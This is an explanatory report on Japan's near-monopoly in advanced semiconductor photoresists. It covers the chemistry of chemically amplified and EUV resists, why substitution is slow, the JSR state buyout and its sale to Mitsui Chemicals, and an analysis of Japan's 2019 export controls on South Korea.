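# Japan's dominance of advanced photoresists as a chokepoint in the chip supply chain

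## How photoresists work and why the advanced kinds are hard to replace

A photoresist, or resist, is a light-sensitive coating that chipmakers use to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Light changes how easily the coating dissolves, so a developing liquid washes away part of it and leaves the rest as a stencil. None of the resist stays in the finished chip, but no factory can pattern a layer without it. A handful of Japanese firms make most of the advanced kinds.

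That combination is why photoresists come up in debates about chokepoints. A chokepoint is an input that a buyer needs, cannot make and can get only from a few suppliers who could withhold it. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, uses the word more narrowly, for items that advanced chip production requires and that only the United States and its allies make. It lists photoresists among the chokepoints for China. A supplier's power also depends on how long buyers would need to replace its product. Even a supplier with 90% of a market has little hold over buyers who can switch in a fortnight.

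### One patterning cycle

Chipmakers build a chip layer by layer and pattern each layer in much the same way. A coating machine drips liquid resist onto a clean wafer and spins the wafer fast, which flings off most of the liquid and leaves a thin, even film. A short bake dries the film. The wafer then moves to a scanner, which projects light onto it using a photomask, a plate carrying the pattern for that layer. With most modern resists, a second bake completes the chemical change the light began. A developer then removes the exposed areas of a "positive" resist or the unexposed areas of a "negative" one.

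The remaining resist protects the material underneath. An etching tool cuts into the wafer where the resist is gone, or another tool implants atoms there. The factory then strips off the leftover resist, cleans and flattens the surface, and starts on the next layer. A leading-edge wafer goes through more than 70 lithography steps, according to SemiAnalysis' 2021 industry analysis *Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, JSR Battle It Out*.

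The smallest feature a scanner can print is roughly R = k₁λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and k₁ depends on the process, including the resist. Chipmakers have reduced R mostly by shortening λ, and each new wavelength has needed its own resists.

| Resist | Wavelength | Energy of one photon | Chip generations |
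|---|---|---|---|
| i-line | 365 nm | 3.4 eV | 350 nm and older |
| KrF | 248 nm | 5.0 eV | about 110–180 nm |
| ArF, dry and immersion | 193 nm | 6.4 eV | about 7–65 nm |
| EUV (extreme ultraviolet) | 13.5 nm | 92 eV | finest layers from about 7 nm down |

The KrF and ArF ranges come from a news report, TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025), and the i-line figure comes from Khan and colleagues. The names of recent chip generations are more labels than measurements. ArF immersion lithography puts water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture (NA) and allows finer lines than dry ArF lithography at the same wavelength.

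Each new generation of chips still needs the older resists in the table. SemiAnalysis counts a little over 20 EUV steps among the 70-odd in TSMC's 3 nm process. Most layers of an advanced chip still rely on 248 and 193 nm light, according to *PFAS-Containing Photo-Acid Generators Used in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023), a paper from the Semiconductor PFAS Consortium, a group of chipmakers and their suppliers. Foundries make the most advanced AI processors on these leading-edge processes, so losing the supply of either ArF immersion or EUV resists would stop production.

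### How a chemically amplified resist works

Nearly all KrF and ArF resists, and the first generations of EUV resists, are chemically amplified. C. Grant Willson and Hiroshi Ito at IBM, with Jean Fréchet of the University of Ottawa, developed the idea when light sources at the shorter wavelengths were still weak, so a resist needed to undergo a lot of chemical change from very little light.

Most of the film is a polymer that carries protecting groups, chemical caps that make it repel water. The developer is a dilute alkaline solution in water, so it cannot dissolve the polymer while the caps are on. The polymer is mixed with a photoacid generator, a molecule that breaks apart and releases a strong acid when it absorbs light. Exposure therefore leaves only an invisible pattern of acid in the film.

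During the bake, the warm acid diffuses through the polymer and removes protecting groups. Because the acid is a catalyst, the reaction doesn't consume it, and each molecule can remove many groups. The Semiconductor PFAS Consortium puts the number at hundreds to several thousand. Polymer that has lost its protecting groups dissolves in the developer, so the exposed areas wash away. Resist makers also add a quencher, a base that neutralizes stray acid before it spreads into areas that should stay unexposed.

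In EUV lithography, electrons rather than light directly activate the acid generator. An EUV photon carries far more energy than the generator needs, and it knocks electrons out of the polymer. Those electrons scatter and knock out more, until a slow one reaches an acid generator and makes it release acid. The acid therefore forms a short distance from where the photon was absorbed.

Experience at one wavelength carries over only partly to the next. The resins in older i-line resists absorb too much light at 248 nm, so KrF resists needed a new polymer, polyhydroxystyrene. Polyhydroxystyrene absorbs too much at 193 nm, so ArF resists needed different polymers, whose protecting groups are harder to remove. Camphorsulfonic acid, which worked in the first commercial KrF resists, was useless with these polymers, and only much stronger fluorinated acids worked. A company that makes good KrF resist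 still has to master a new polymer and a new acid before it can sell ArF resist.

### Counting photons

EUV resists face a difficulty that comes from the energy of EUV photons and affects every company, however skilled. A photon's energy is E = hc/λ, where hc is about 1,240 electronvolt-nanometres, so a photon carries 6.4 eV at 193 nm and 92 eV at 13.5 nm.

An exposure dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre delivers 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, or about 1,870 eV, to each square nanometre. That amounts to about 290 photons per square nanometre at 193 nm but only about 20 at 13.5 nm, because photons at the shorter wavelength each carry more energy.

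Photons arrive at random. If a spot receives N photons on average, the actual number varies by about √N, a relative noise of 1/√N. For 290 photons that is 6%, and for 20 it is 22%. A typical organic film 35 nm thick also absorbs only about 15% of the EUV light that hits it, according to *Recent Advances in Metal-Oxide-Based Photoresists for EUV Lithography* (Hasan, Deeb and colleagues, 2024). That leaves about three useful photons per square nanometre and a relative noise of nearly 60%. A printed line averages over many square nanometres, so its edges are much less ragged than that. But EUV still starts with nearly four times the relative noise, which causes rough edges, broken lines and accidental bridges between lines.

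Every remedy has a drawback. More light reduces the noise, but halving it takes four times the dose, so the scanner, which cost about $150 million in 2021, processes fewer wafers an hour. A more sensitive resist needs less light, but then fewer photons determine where each edge falls. Letting the acid travel further in the bake smooths the edges but blurs the pattern. Engineers call this the trade-off between resolution, line-edge roughness and sensitivity. They commonly score resists with a single number, Z = (half-pitch)³ × (edge roughness)² × dose, where half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. A lower Z is better, and only better chemistry can lower it, because a resist that moves along the trade-off keeps the same Z.

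The first EUV resists had an edge roughness of about 2.5 nm, and later chemically amplified ones remain above 1.7 nm, according to *Recent efforts of vapour-phase strategies for EUV resist* (Chu, Le and colleagues, 2026). The industry's roadmap target is 0.7 nm by 2035. Going from 1.7 nm to 0.7 nm at the same resolution and dose means cutting Z about sixfold.

### Metal-oxide and dry-deposited resists

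A metal-oxide resist works without the acid. Its film consists of tiny clusters of metal (usually tin) and oxygen atoms. Organic groups coat each cluster, keeping it soluble and separate from its neighbours. EUV exposure breaks the bonds between tin and carbon, so the organic groups detach. The exposed tin atoms then link to neighbouring clusters, forming a hard network that the developer cannot dissolve.

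Tin also absorbs more of the light. Hasan and colleagues cite measurements in which tin-oxide resists absorbed EUV two to three times as strongly as polymers did. Inpria, the American company that pioneered these resists and is now owned by the Japanese resist maker JSR, claims about five times, as Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chemical giant JSR expands to Taiwan for EUV photoresist production* reported in 2026. The lower figure is safer, and even that would raise the three useful photons in the example to between six and eight. Metal-oxide resists also blur the pattern less. Chu and colleagues report that acid in a conventional resist spreads about 7 nm, while the electrons that trigger the reactions in a metal-oxide resist travel 1 to 3 nm.

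The drawback of metal-oxide resists is that specks of metal left behind after development cause defects. In 2021, the best rate that the equipment maker Tokyo Electron claimed for the process was still about 70 defects per wafer per pass. The technology has advanced since then, and JSR planned to start mass production at a metal-oxide resist plant in South Korea in 2026, for EUV layers in memory chips.

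Dry-deposited resists are usually tin compounds as well, but they reach the wafer as a vapour. The American chip-equipment maker Lam Research (2020) announced the approach with the Dutch scanner maker ASML and the Belgian research centre imec. In one version, a tin compound reacts with water vapour at 70 °C and forms a solid film. Gas or plasma can also replace the liquid developer, which can pull the resist lines over as it drains from between them. In January 2025 Semiconductor Digest carried Lam's announcement that a leading memory maker had chosen Lam's dry resist for producing its most advanced chips.

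This is probably the most serious technical threat to the incumbents, because it replaces a chemical company's liquid resist with a coating deposited in an equipment company's vacuum chamber. Japanese companies are still involved, however. Gelest, one of the two partners Lam named for its tin compounds, belongs to the Mitsubishi Chemical Group, and JSR and Lam settled a patent dispute in 2025 by licensing each other's technology. Both tin-based approaches also target EUV layers, and the many ArF layers beneath still need conventional resist.

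### Why substitution is slow

Advanced resists are hard to replace partly because nobody can calculate a good recipe. A modern resist often contains three or four different acid generators, blended to control how strong the acid is and how far it spreads. Chemists cannot easily measure that spread, so they vary the mixture, print test patterns and look at the results. Changing one acid generator in a finished resist takes nearly as much work as developing the resist did, according to the Semiconductor PFAS Consortium. A rival might well learn a resist's ingredients by analysing a sample, but would still lack the knowledge, gained from years of failed mixtures, of how to adjust it for the next customer.

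Purity is another obstacle, and it begins with the resist maker's suppliers. The newest chemically amplified resists attach the acid generator to the polymer to spread it more evenly. Murashige (2023) explained in *Trends in High-End Photoresists*, a report for Mizuho Bank, that each of these ingredients needs its own synthesis kiln to prevent contamination. To make small quantities of many varieties, raw-material firms must therefore invest in equipment they cannot use for anything else. Murashige counts the long-standing trust between these firms and Japanese resist makers as a competitive advantage. Buyers have reason to be strict, since a problem with photoresist at one TSMC plant in 2019 cost the company $550 million.

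Advanced resists are also hard to replace because they need extensive testing. A resist has to suit a particular customer's scanner, coating tools and etching process. According to Tom's Hardware, each new chip generation takes hundreds of test cycles between supplier and chipmaker. EUV scanners are too expensive for resist makers to own. When Murashige was writing, even the Japanese firms had to fly their samples to Taiwan, South Korea, the United States or Belgium to test them, and shipping alone could add weeks to a cycle. So a newcomer has to find a leading chipmaker that is willing to use scarce scanner time on an unproven resist, even though it already has one that works.

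Once a promising resist exists, the chipmaker must qualify it, which means testing and approving it for one particular production step. The Semiconductor PFAS Consortium breaks the process down:

- two to five months of patterning tests, to settle on a formulation that meets the layer's specifications
- one to three months of checks with the rest of the process, including defects and film thickness
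- two to six months of pilot production on a fraction of real wafers
- two to three months to write the resist into the official process and replace the old stock

That makes seven to 17 months if everything goes right the first time, and more than two years if masks or pilot runs need repeating. The cost is $350,000 to $1.6 million per resist. Developing the formulation beforehand takes at least another year and can take more than five.

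The consortium wrote its paper to show how hard a ban on certain fluorinated chemicals would be, so it had reason to choose long estimates. But other reporting also supports long estimates. When war in the Middle East tightened supplies of resist solvents, TrendForce's *Japan Photoresist Suppliers Flag Shortage Amid >40% Middle East Naphtha Reliance* (2026) relayed that Samsung and SK hynix must requalify a resist even if only its raw materials change, which typically takes about a year, or longer for leading-edge processes. A chipmaker also cannot run all its qualifications at once, because if several new resists go into the same wafers and the yield drops, engineers struggle to tell which one caused it.

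The photoresist market is hardly large enough to justify the effort of entering it. Khan and colleagues put the whole market at $3.3 billion in 2019, less than 1% of chip sales of about $445 billion, and advanced resists are only part of it. Incumbents can spread their research costs over decades of products and customers, while an entrant must pay for all its research up front to win a small share. Chipmakers save very little by switching to a cheaper resist and can lose a great deal if it fails. A government that cared more about security than profit could easily fund the research, but the test cycles would be much harder to secure.

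Buyers also cannot simply stockpile, because high-end resists last only three to six months, according to the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, cited by TrendForce. Less demanding products may keep for longer. Kayaku Advanced Materials' *Shelf Life Policy* guarantees at least six months of remaining shelf life at shipment for one of its lines. Major chipmakers hold several weeks' to a few months' stock of key materials, and one estimate during the solvent shortage was that inventories plus some American supply could sustain output for about six months. Qualifying a replacement resist takes longer than that, even at its quickest. A chipmaker can keep producing through a cut-off if it has already approved a second supplier's resist for the same step, provided that supplier has spare capacity and is not subject to the same government's export controls.

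## The Japanese suppliers, their market shares and the state's purchase of JSR

Five Japanese companies lead the business in advanced resist: JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical, Sumitomo Chemical and Fujifilm. A chipmaker looking for a second supplier will usually find another Japanese company. The five compete to supply resist for each production step, but the Japanese government controls what they all export from Japan.

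### The five companies

JSR began in 1957 as Japan Synthetic Rubber and later applied its knowledge of polymers to plastics and chip materials, according to its company brochure, *会社案内* (2025). It sells KrF, dry and immersion ArF, and EUV resists. Mitsui Chemicals, which has agreed to buy JSR, describes it as the only company that can supply both chemically amplified and metal-oxide resists for EUV, according to *三井化学、JSRを1兆8400億円で買収へ 政投銀と共同出資、27年度下期の完了目指す* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

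Tokyo Ohka Kogyo is the specialist among the five, and most of its sales come from resists and the high-purity chemicals used with them. Shin-Etsu, Sumitomo Chemical and Fujifilm are much larger groups for which resists are a sideline. Shin-Etsu is best known for silicon wafers and PVC, Sumitomo Chemical's products range from petrochemicals to pesticides, and Fujifilm made photographic film before it made resists.

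The Japanese suppliers all entered the market late. Eastman Kodak supplied many of the resists for the early American chip industry. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo began selling resists only in the late 1960s, and JSR about a decade later. By the late 1980s Japanese chipmakers sold about half the world's chips, so Japanese resist makers had large and demanding customers nearby. Each move to a shorter wavelength probably helped them too, because it required new chemistry that made the American companies' experience with older resists less valuable.

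### How large the Japanese share is

Published estimates of Japanese companies' market share range from about 70–75% to 90% for semiconductor resists and from about 90% to 95% for EUV resists. Many come from market-research firms, and people often repeat them without the year or the method.

Even JSR's rank is uncertain. The Japan Times (2025) called it the world's largest photoresist maker, while Mitsui's presentation on the acquisition ranked it second. Mitsui's ranking is more convincing, since a company justifying an expensive purchase has no reason to understate its target's position.

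| What the figure covers | Published figure | Year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese companies, all semiconductor resists | about 70–75% to 90% | varies, often unstated | often unstated |
| Japanese companies, EUV resists | about 90–95% | varies, often unstated | often unstated |
| JSR, all photoresists | largest in the world | 2025 | company rank in a press report |
| JSR, all photoresists | second-largest in the world | 2026 | company rank in the buyer's presentation |
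| Individual companies, ArF and EUV resists | no sound, comparable figures | – | – |

Percentages for individual companies' ArF and EUV sales do circulate, but without a common year and basis they cannot show who leads whom.

Japan's measured market share can vary widely with several choices, including whether to count revenue or volume. Advanced resists cost far more per litre than older ones, and Japanese companies are strongest in advanced resists. Suppose a market has 80 litres of older resist at a price of 1 per litre and 20 litres of advanced resist at a price of 10. If Japanese companies sell 60% of the older resist and 95% of the advanced, they have 67% of the volume but 85% of the revenue.

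Estimates of Japan's share also depend on whether they count by headquarters or by factory. If Japanese companies had 90% of sales but made a sixth of their output abroad, factories in Japan would account for only 75%, which alone could explain the whole gap between the low and high estimates. JSR's *臨時報告書* (2026), a regulatory filing, lists a subsidiary in Leuven, Belgium, whose business is making EUV resist. A count by ultimate owner also includes the sales of Inpria, JSR's American metal-oxide subsidiary, in Japan's share.

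The Japanese share also depends on how the market is defined. Including photoresists for displays and circuit boards lowers it, because companies outside Japan have more of that business. A newer problem is that a survey of liquid resist sales could miss Lam Research's dry resist entirely, because chipmakers buy it as equipment and raw chemicals.

Market share by factory location is a better measure of Japan's leverage than share by company headquarters, because an export licence covers goods that leave Japan. It can still understate that leverage, since a factory abroad may depend on ingredients from Japan. The exact percentage also matters. If Japanese companies make a share *s* of the world's resist and all of it disappears, the remaining producers must multiply their output by 1/(1 − *s*) to fill the gap. They would have to make four times as much if the share were 75%, ten times as much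 at 90% and twenty times as much at 95%. Chipmakers would also have to qualify the replacements.

The gap between the two counts will probably widen, because Japanese companies are building near their customers. JSR is building its metal-oxide resist plant in South Korea, and in April 2026 it announced a joint venture in Taiwan to make advanced electronic materials. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo has invested in new plants in Japan and South Korea and bought a German company, micro resist technology, according to Quartr's *Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (4186) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). Adeka, a Japanese supplier of acid generators and other resist ingredients, is also expanding.

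### Rivals outside Japan

The main American rival is Qnity, the electronics business that DuPont spun off in November 2025. Its resist business descends from Shipley, one of the American firms that led the market before the Japanese did. Germany's Merck and South Korea's Dongjin Semichem also make resists. Chipmakers that qualify a resist from any of these three companies gain a possible source outside Japan.

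Lam is a different sort of rival because its resist is dry. JSR (2025) announced that Lam and JSR's Inpria had ended their patent dispute in September 2025 with a non-exclusive cross-licence and an agreement to collaborate on dry resist for EUV and other materials. JSR therefore cannot rely on the disputed patents to keep Lam's process off the market.

In May 2026, Inpria reached a similar settlement with Entegris, an American supplier of chipmaking materials. The two companies cross-licensed their metal-oxide resist patents and ended a challenge at the US patent office, according to Semicon Leaders Asia. JSR therefore has a strong position in metal-oxide resists, but not a monopoly.

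### The state takes JSR private

JSR itself started the talks that led to its nationalization when it approached JIC Capital, the private equity arm of the state-backed fund Japan Investment Corporation (JIC), in November 2022. JSR's *FAQ Regarding scheduled commencement of the tender offer by JICC-02, Ltd* explains why. Chipmakers and equipment makers were growing larger and bargaining harder with their suppliers. Foreign materials companies had gained money, staff and technology through big mergers, while Japanese ones had stayed separate. JSR also had a low share in some chip materials and was absent from others.

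JIC announced the takeover on 26 June 2023, offering ¥4,350 a share, 34.5% above the last closing price, or about ¥900 billion in all. Eric Johnson, then JSR's chief executive, complained that JSR and its domestic competitors were "spending money redundantly". The opinion piece that quotes him, carried by Advisor Perspectives (2023), supported consolidation but warned that the deal would fail if JSR became an ordinary state-owned enterprise.

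According to a Reuters interview in the Philippine newspaper Malaya, JIC Capital head Shogo Ikeuchi wanted JSR to combine with other companies and win dominant positions in specialty materials, a broader plan than merging resist makers. JIC's basic policy was to relist JSR once the business had grown.

China's antitrust review delayed the takeover. JIC notified the Chinese regulator on 14 September 2023 and was still waiting for a decision when China raised the sales threshold for such reviews in January 2024. The takeover no longer met the threshold, so JIC withdrew its filing on 19 February, and China never formally approved the takeover.

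The tender offer ran from 19 March to 16 April 2024. JSR reported that shareholders tendered about 175 million shares, a little over 84% of the total. This exceeded the minimum of about 138.5 million, so the buyer could go ahead and buy out the remaining shareholders. JSR left the Tokyo Stock Exchange on 25 June 2024.

### Restructuring under JIC

JIC's first large problem was JSR's life sciences business, which made diagnostics and drug-manufacturing materials and did research for pharmaceutical companies. Ikeuchi still called it a core business just after the takeover, according to Mergermarket's *JSR may review life sciences portfolio, carve-out could be option*.

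In the year to March 2025 JSR made a net loss of ¥217.7 billion. Japan Investment Corporation's *バイアウト投資等に係るJICの取組について* (2025), a progress report to a Finance Ministry panel, attributes ¥157.6 billion of the loss to write-downs of life sciences and other assets, ¥40.5 billion to accounting charges that followed the buyout, and ¥12 billion to restructuring. Most of the loss was therefore non-cash, and JSR's semiconductor materials business made record profits that year.

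The losses still changed the plan. Johnson left in March 2025, and his successor, Tetsuro Hori, said JSR was not ready to make acquisitions and had to fix its life sciences business first (Nussey and Uranaka, 2025, *JSR’s incoming CEO signals focus on finances, retreat from sector M&A ambitions*). JIC said consolidation was still the goal, but by July its policy was for JSR to grow on its own for now and to pursue a new listing together with industry restructuring later.

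JSR had by then made one acquisition in its main field under JIC, buying the high-purity chemicals maker Yamanaka Hutech in August 2024. Otherwise it was mostly selling:

- In April 2025 it transferred an emulsions business to the chemical company Nippon Shokubai, as JSR's *Notice of Spin-off and Completion of Stock Transfer at ETEC* (2025) records.
- In October 2025 it completed the sale of its diagnostics business to Tokuyama, another Japanese chemical company.
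- In March 2026 it completed the sale of its bioprocess materials business to Merck, the German company that also competes with it in resists.
- In November 2025 it agreed to sell Crown Bioscience, a contract research company, to a subsidiary of China's Adicon. JSR's *Notice Regarding the Share Transfer of Crown Bioscience* (2025) gave mid-2026 as the expected completion date, but Mitsui's disclosure in November 2026 still listed contract research among the non-core businesses under review.

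JSR made a record net profit of ¥60.7 billion in the year to March 2026, on sales of ¥440.7 billion, according to Japan Investment Corporation's *バイアウト投資等に係るJICの取組について* (2026). Much of the swing from loss to profit came from fewer write-downs, but growth in electronic materials also contributed.

### The sale to Mitsui Chemicals

The Japan Times (2024) reported that Hidehito Takahashi, chief executive of the chip materials maker Resonac, said before the tender offer that his company might want a stake in JSR when JIC sold. In May 2026, Uranaka and Nussey reported for Reuters that JIC was considering a sale, that AI spending had raised the value of chip suppliers, and that Fujifilm and Mitsubishi Chemical were interested.

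JIC chose Mitsui Chemicals to buy JSR, and the two signed an agreement on 9 November 2026. Jiji Press's *(Update) Mitsui Chemicals Announces Deal to Acquire JSR* (2026) called it the largest acquisition in the history of Japan's chemical industry. The price is about ¥1.84 trillion, which Mitsui disclosed as ¥1,392.1 billion for the equity and an expected ¥447.9 billion of debt and similar obligations. The equity price is about 1.5 times JIC's 2023 offer, but the fund's return also depends on how it financed the buyout.

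The state will keep a financial interest through the government-owned Development Bank of Japan, which will contribute ¥200 billion and hold non-voting preferred shares, leaving Mitsui with all the voting rights. Mitsui will initially borrow the other ¥1.64 trillion from banks. It plans to repay part of that by issuing up to ¥150 billion of shares, raising other long-term funds and selling assets, possibly including what remains of JSR's life sciences business.

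The companies aim to complete the sale between October 2027 and March 2028, the second half of fiscal 2027. They need clearance from competition and foreign-investment authorities in Japan and abroad, and Mitsui said it could not predict precisely how long that would take. JIC's funds will own JSR until the sale closes.

Mitsui makes pellicles, which are thin membranes that keep dust off photomasks, and tapes that protect wafers during later processing. It hopes to sell these together with JSR's resists to the same customers. By fiscal 2035 Mitsui wants the combination to add ¥40 billion a year to profit, half from higher sales and half from lower costs. JSR's digital business, which covers chip, display and optical materials, earned ¥63.2 billion in core operating profit in the year to March 2026, compared with ¥36.9 billion for Mitsui's electronics division.

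### Did state ownership consolidate the industry?

JIC received proposals from several companies and chose Mitsui partly because it expected faster research, a wider product range and further restructuring under Mitsui, according to 日本時事新聞. This reasoning has some merit, because JSR is leaving state ownership with a clearer focus on chip materials, and its next owner can offer customers more than resists. State ownership may also have made it easier for JSR to write off so much of its life sciences business in one year, although JSR's own board could have sold the same units without the state.

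But Mitsui is not one of the five big resist makers, so after the sale there will still be five, each with its own research budget, and the duplication Johnson complained about will remain. A sale to Fujifilm would have combined two of the five. Under JIC, JSR bought only one chip-materials company, Yamanaka Hutech, and the new stock-market listing never happened.

More mergers led by JSR are also unlikely soon. Mitsui's net debt will exceed four times its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA) once the deal closes. Mitsui aims to bring the ratio below four within three years and below three after five, and it has frozen large acquisitions in the meantime. If the deal closes on schedule, the freeze could last into the early 2030s.

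So far, JIC has restructured JSR much more than it has restructured the industry. The Mitsui deal is a real but late step in Ikeuchi's plan, which covered chip materials in general, but JIC has made no progress in combining resist makers.

That failure matters less for Japan's leverage than for efficiency. A merger between two of the five companies would not have raised Japan's share of the market, because both were Japanese. It would have left chipmakers with fewer independent suppliers, which could have encouraged them to qualify resists from Qnity, Merck or Dongjin. The government also does not need to own a resist maker to restrict its exports. All five were listed companies when Japan tightened its controls on shipments to South Korea in 2019.

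## Japan's 2019 export restrictions on South Korea

On 4 July 2019 Japan tightened its controls on exports to South Korea of photoresists, hydrogen fluoride (which etches and cleans wafers) and fluorinated polyimide (a plastic used in displays). Exporters had been able to ship all three under bulk licences but now needed an individual licence for each contract. Japan did not ban exports, and the controls covered only a small part of the resist trade, though the change looked like the use of a chokepoint because South Korea had bought 88% of its imported resist from Japan in 2018.

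### From bulk to individual licences

A bulk licence covers many shipments for up to three years and leaves most of the checking to the exporter. With an individual licence, officials at Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) also check each deal. The exporter submits the contract and a certificate that the buyer will not put the goods to military use or pass them on without consent. These details come from *On the Update of the Application of Export Controls* (2019) by the Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC), a Japanese non-governmental body that specializes in export controls. CISTEC stressed that one licence covers a whole contract rather than a single shipment, and that the 90-day review period reported in the news was a standard processing time that many applications would not need.

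METI announced the change on 1 July, three days before it took effect. The new rule also covered the technology for making the three materials, including technology that accompanies exports of manufacturing equipment. A Japanese company that wanted to avoid the controls by making resist in South Korea could therefore need METI's permission to transfer its technology there.

METI also began removing South Korea from its "white list" of preferred trading partners and completed the removal on 28 August. The change was limited, because exporters with strict internal controls could still use bulk licences for almost everything except the three materials. South Korea complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 11 September and dropped Japan from its own preferred list a week later.

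METI said it made the change because trust between the two countries had broken down and "inappropriate cases" had occurred in exports to South Korea. It would not describe the cases, saying they concerned individual companies' business. CISTEC's *On the Revision of Japan's Application of Export Controls* (2019) suggested some possible cases. South Korean chipmakers had sent about 4,000 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride to their factories in China in 2018, apparently including Japanese material licensed only for use in South Korea. Seoul had also disclosed 156 unauthorized exports of sensitive goods since 2015.

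News media mostly called the change retaliation, as Makioka and Zhang (2024) note in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*. In 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans forced to work for them during the Second World War. Japan protested that a 1965 treaty had already settled such claims.

Both explanations can be true, but METI's explanation is much weaker for photoresists than for hydrogen fluoride. Hydrogen fluoride is a raw material for the nerve agent sarin, and there was at least evidence that some had been diverted. None of the incidents CISTEC described involved photoresist.

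### Which resists needed a licence

Japan's controls apply only to goods on its control list, which for resists follows the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on exports with military uses. The Wassenaar list covers resists optimized for wavelengths shorter than 193 nm, which includes EUV resists (13.5 nm) but not ArF resists (193 nm) or KrF resists (248 nm).

According to CISTEC, the licence requirement applied only to EUV resists, which were less than 1% of the total, and resists for chips then in mass production needed no licence. South Korea's memory factories used ArF and KrF resists in 2019, so the controls did not affect their supply. The controls mainly threatened Samsung's plans for EUV.

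Hydrogen fluoride had no such exemption. The control list covered nearly all the high-purity grade that chipmakers use, under a separate agreement on chemical and biological weapons.

By the start of November 2019, METI had granted three licences for EUV resist, each after about 30 to 40 days, and two for gaseous hydrogen fluoride, after 50 to 90 days. It had not yet granted any for liquid hydrogen fluoride. Reuters reported the first approval of hydrogen fluoride on 29 August, and *Japan allows first exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea* (Jin, 2019) noted that Japan had by then approved resist exports twice.

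### Makioka and Zhang's study

Ryo Makioka and Hongyong Zhang, economists at Japan's Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry, have produced the most detailed evidence of how the controls affected trade. They used monthly Japanese and South Korean customs data from January 2018 to May 2021.

Simply comparing exports before and after July 2019 would mislead, because the memory-chip market slumped that year and the pandemic followed. Makioka and Zhang instead used a difference-in-differences comparison. They asked whether Japanese exports of, say, resist to South Korea changed by more than Japanese exports of resist to other countries and of related chemicals to South Korea. In simplified form, they estimated

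ln(exports) = β × (controlled material going to South Korea) + country-month effects + product-month effects + country-product effects

with a separate β for each quarter. The country-month effects absorb anything that hit all of South Korea's purchases in a given month, such as a lockdown. The product-month effects absorb worldwide swings in demand for one material, and the country-product effects absorb permanent differences in how much of a product each country buys. What remains in β is the change particular to the controlled material on the controlled route, compared with the first quarter of 2018. The method assumes that without the controls, this trade would have moved in parallel with the rest.

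The usual tests of statistical significance are unreliable here because the controls affected only one country and three materials. So Makioka and Zhang repeated the estimate 1,000 times, each time pretending that some other product or destination had been subject to the controls. These placebo estimates show how large an effect can appear by chance. A real effect should lie outside the middle 90% of them.

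| Trade flow | Estimated change, third quarter of 2019 |
|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride, Japan to South Korea | down 96.8% |
| Photoresist, Japan to South Korea | no clear change |
| Fluorinated polyimide, Japan to South Korea | no clear change |
| Photoresist, Belgium to South Korea | up 947.5% |
| Chipmaking equipment, Netherlands to South Korea | down 98.6% |
| Chipmaking equipment, Germany to South Korea | down 97.4% |

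The collapse in Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea is the firmest result. It is far outside the placebo range, persisted into 2021, and is visible in the raw data. Its exact size is less certain. An earlier version of the paper, Makioka and Zhang (2023), estimated a fall of 87.9% rather than 96.8%, which would leave nearly four times as much trade. South Korea's total imports of hydrogen fluoride barely changed, while purchases from the United States and Taiwan rose.

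Makioka and Zhang also checked their results with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unaffected trade flows chosen to track the affected one before July 2019. For hydrogen fluoride from Japan, the mix was mostly South Korean imports of hydrogen fluoride from China and of similar chemicals from Japan. The pattern was the same for both hydrogen fluoride and photoresist.

The equipment estimates deserve much less confidence. Makioka and Zhang suggest that South Korean chipmakers stopped buying machines because they could not be sure of getting the chemicals to run them. But the fall was brief, and EUV scanners are so expensive that moving a few deliveries from one quarter to the next can greatly change a quarterly figure. Weak memory demand in 2019 also gave chipmakers a reason to delay purchases. The estimated 725% rise in South Korean equipment exports to China is open to the same doubts,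 although Samsung and SK hynix do have factories there.

### The Belgian route

The rise in the value of resist imports from Belgium is a better clue to what happened to EUV resist. The rise came almost entirely from a higher price per kilogram rather than more kilograms, which suggests that a small amount of very expensive resist was added to imports of cheap material.

A small amount of EUV resist could produce a 947.5% rise in the value of these imports. In 2018, South Korea imported about $3.9 million of goods in this category from Belgium at an average of $5.52 a kilogram, or roughly $1 million and 175 tonnes a quarter. A rise that large would take the quarterly value to about $10 million. At $4,000 a kilogram, a typical price for EUV resist, 2.3 tonnes would account for the whole increase while adding little more than 1% to the weight.

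This fits news reports that Samsung had started buying EUV resist from a joint venture in Belgium between JSR and the research centre imec. Makioka and Zhang count this as a successful substitution away from Japan, but Samsung avoided Japanese export licences by buying from a Japanese supplier's plant abroad. Samsung could switch so quickly because the plant already existed, so the speed of the switch is weak evidence of how long it would have needed to qualify a resist from a company with no Japanese owner.

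### What the customs data could miss

Resist exports from Japan did not clearly fall, but the customs category is too broad to show much about the controlled resists. It combines EUV resist with cheaper resists that needed no licence. Makioka and Zhang report that the controlled resists were less than 1% of the category by weight, though their share by value may not have been negligible.

South Korea imported about $398 million of resist from Japan in 2018, at an average of $150 a kilogram, or about 2,650 tonnes. If 1% of that had been EUV resist, it would have weighed 26.5 tonnes. At $4,000 a kilogram, it would have been worth $106 million, or 27% of the total. The result depends heavily on the true share by weight, and somewhat on the price, which Makioka and Zhang give as $3,500 to $4,400:

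| Controlled share by weight | Share of value at $3,500/kg | At $4,000/kg | At $4,400/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | 27% | 29% |
| 0.5% | 12% | 13% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 3% | 3% |

So the controlled resists could have made up at most roughly a quarter of the value of the trade, given that their share by weight was below 1%. This estimate combines an average price from 2018, a weight share from 2019 and an EUV price from a 2023 market report. It also assumes that the 1% ceiling holds for shipments to South Korea in particular. The true share in 2019 was probably much lower, because chipmakers had barely begun to use EUV.

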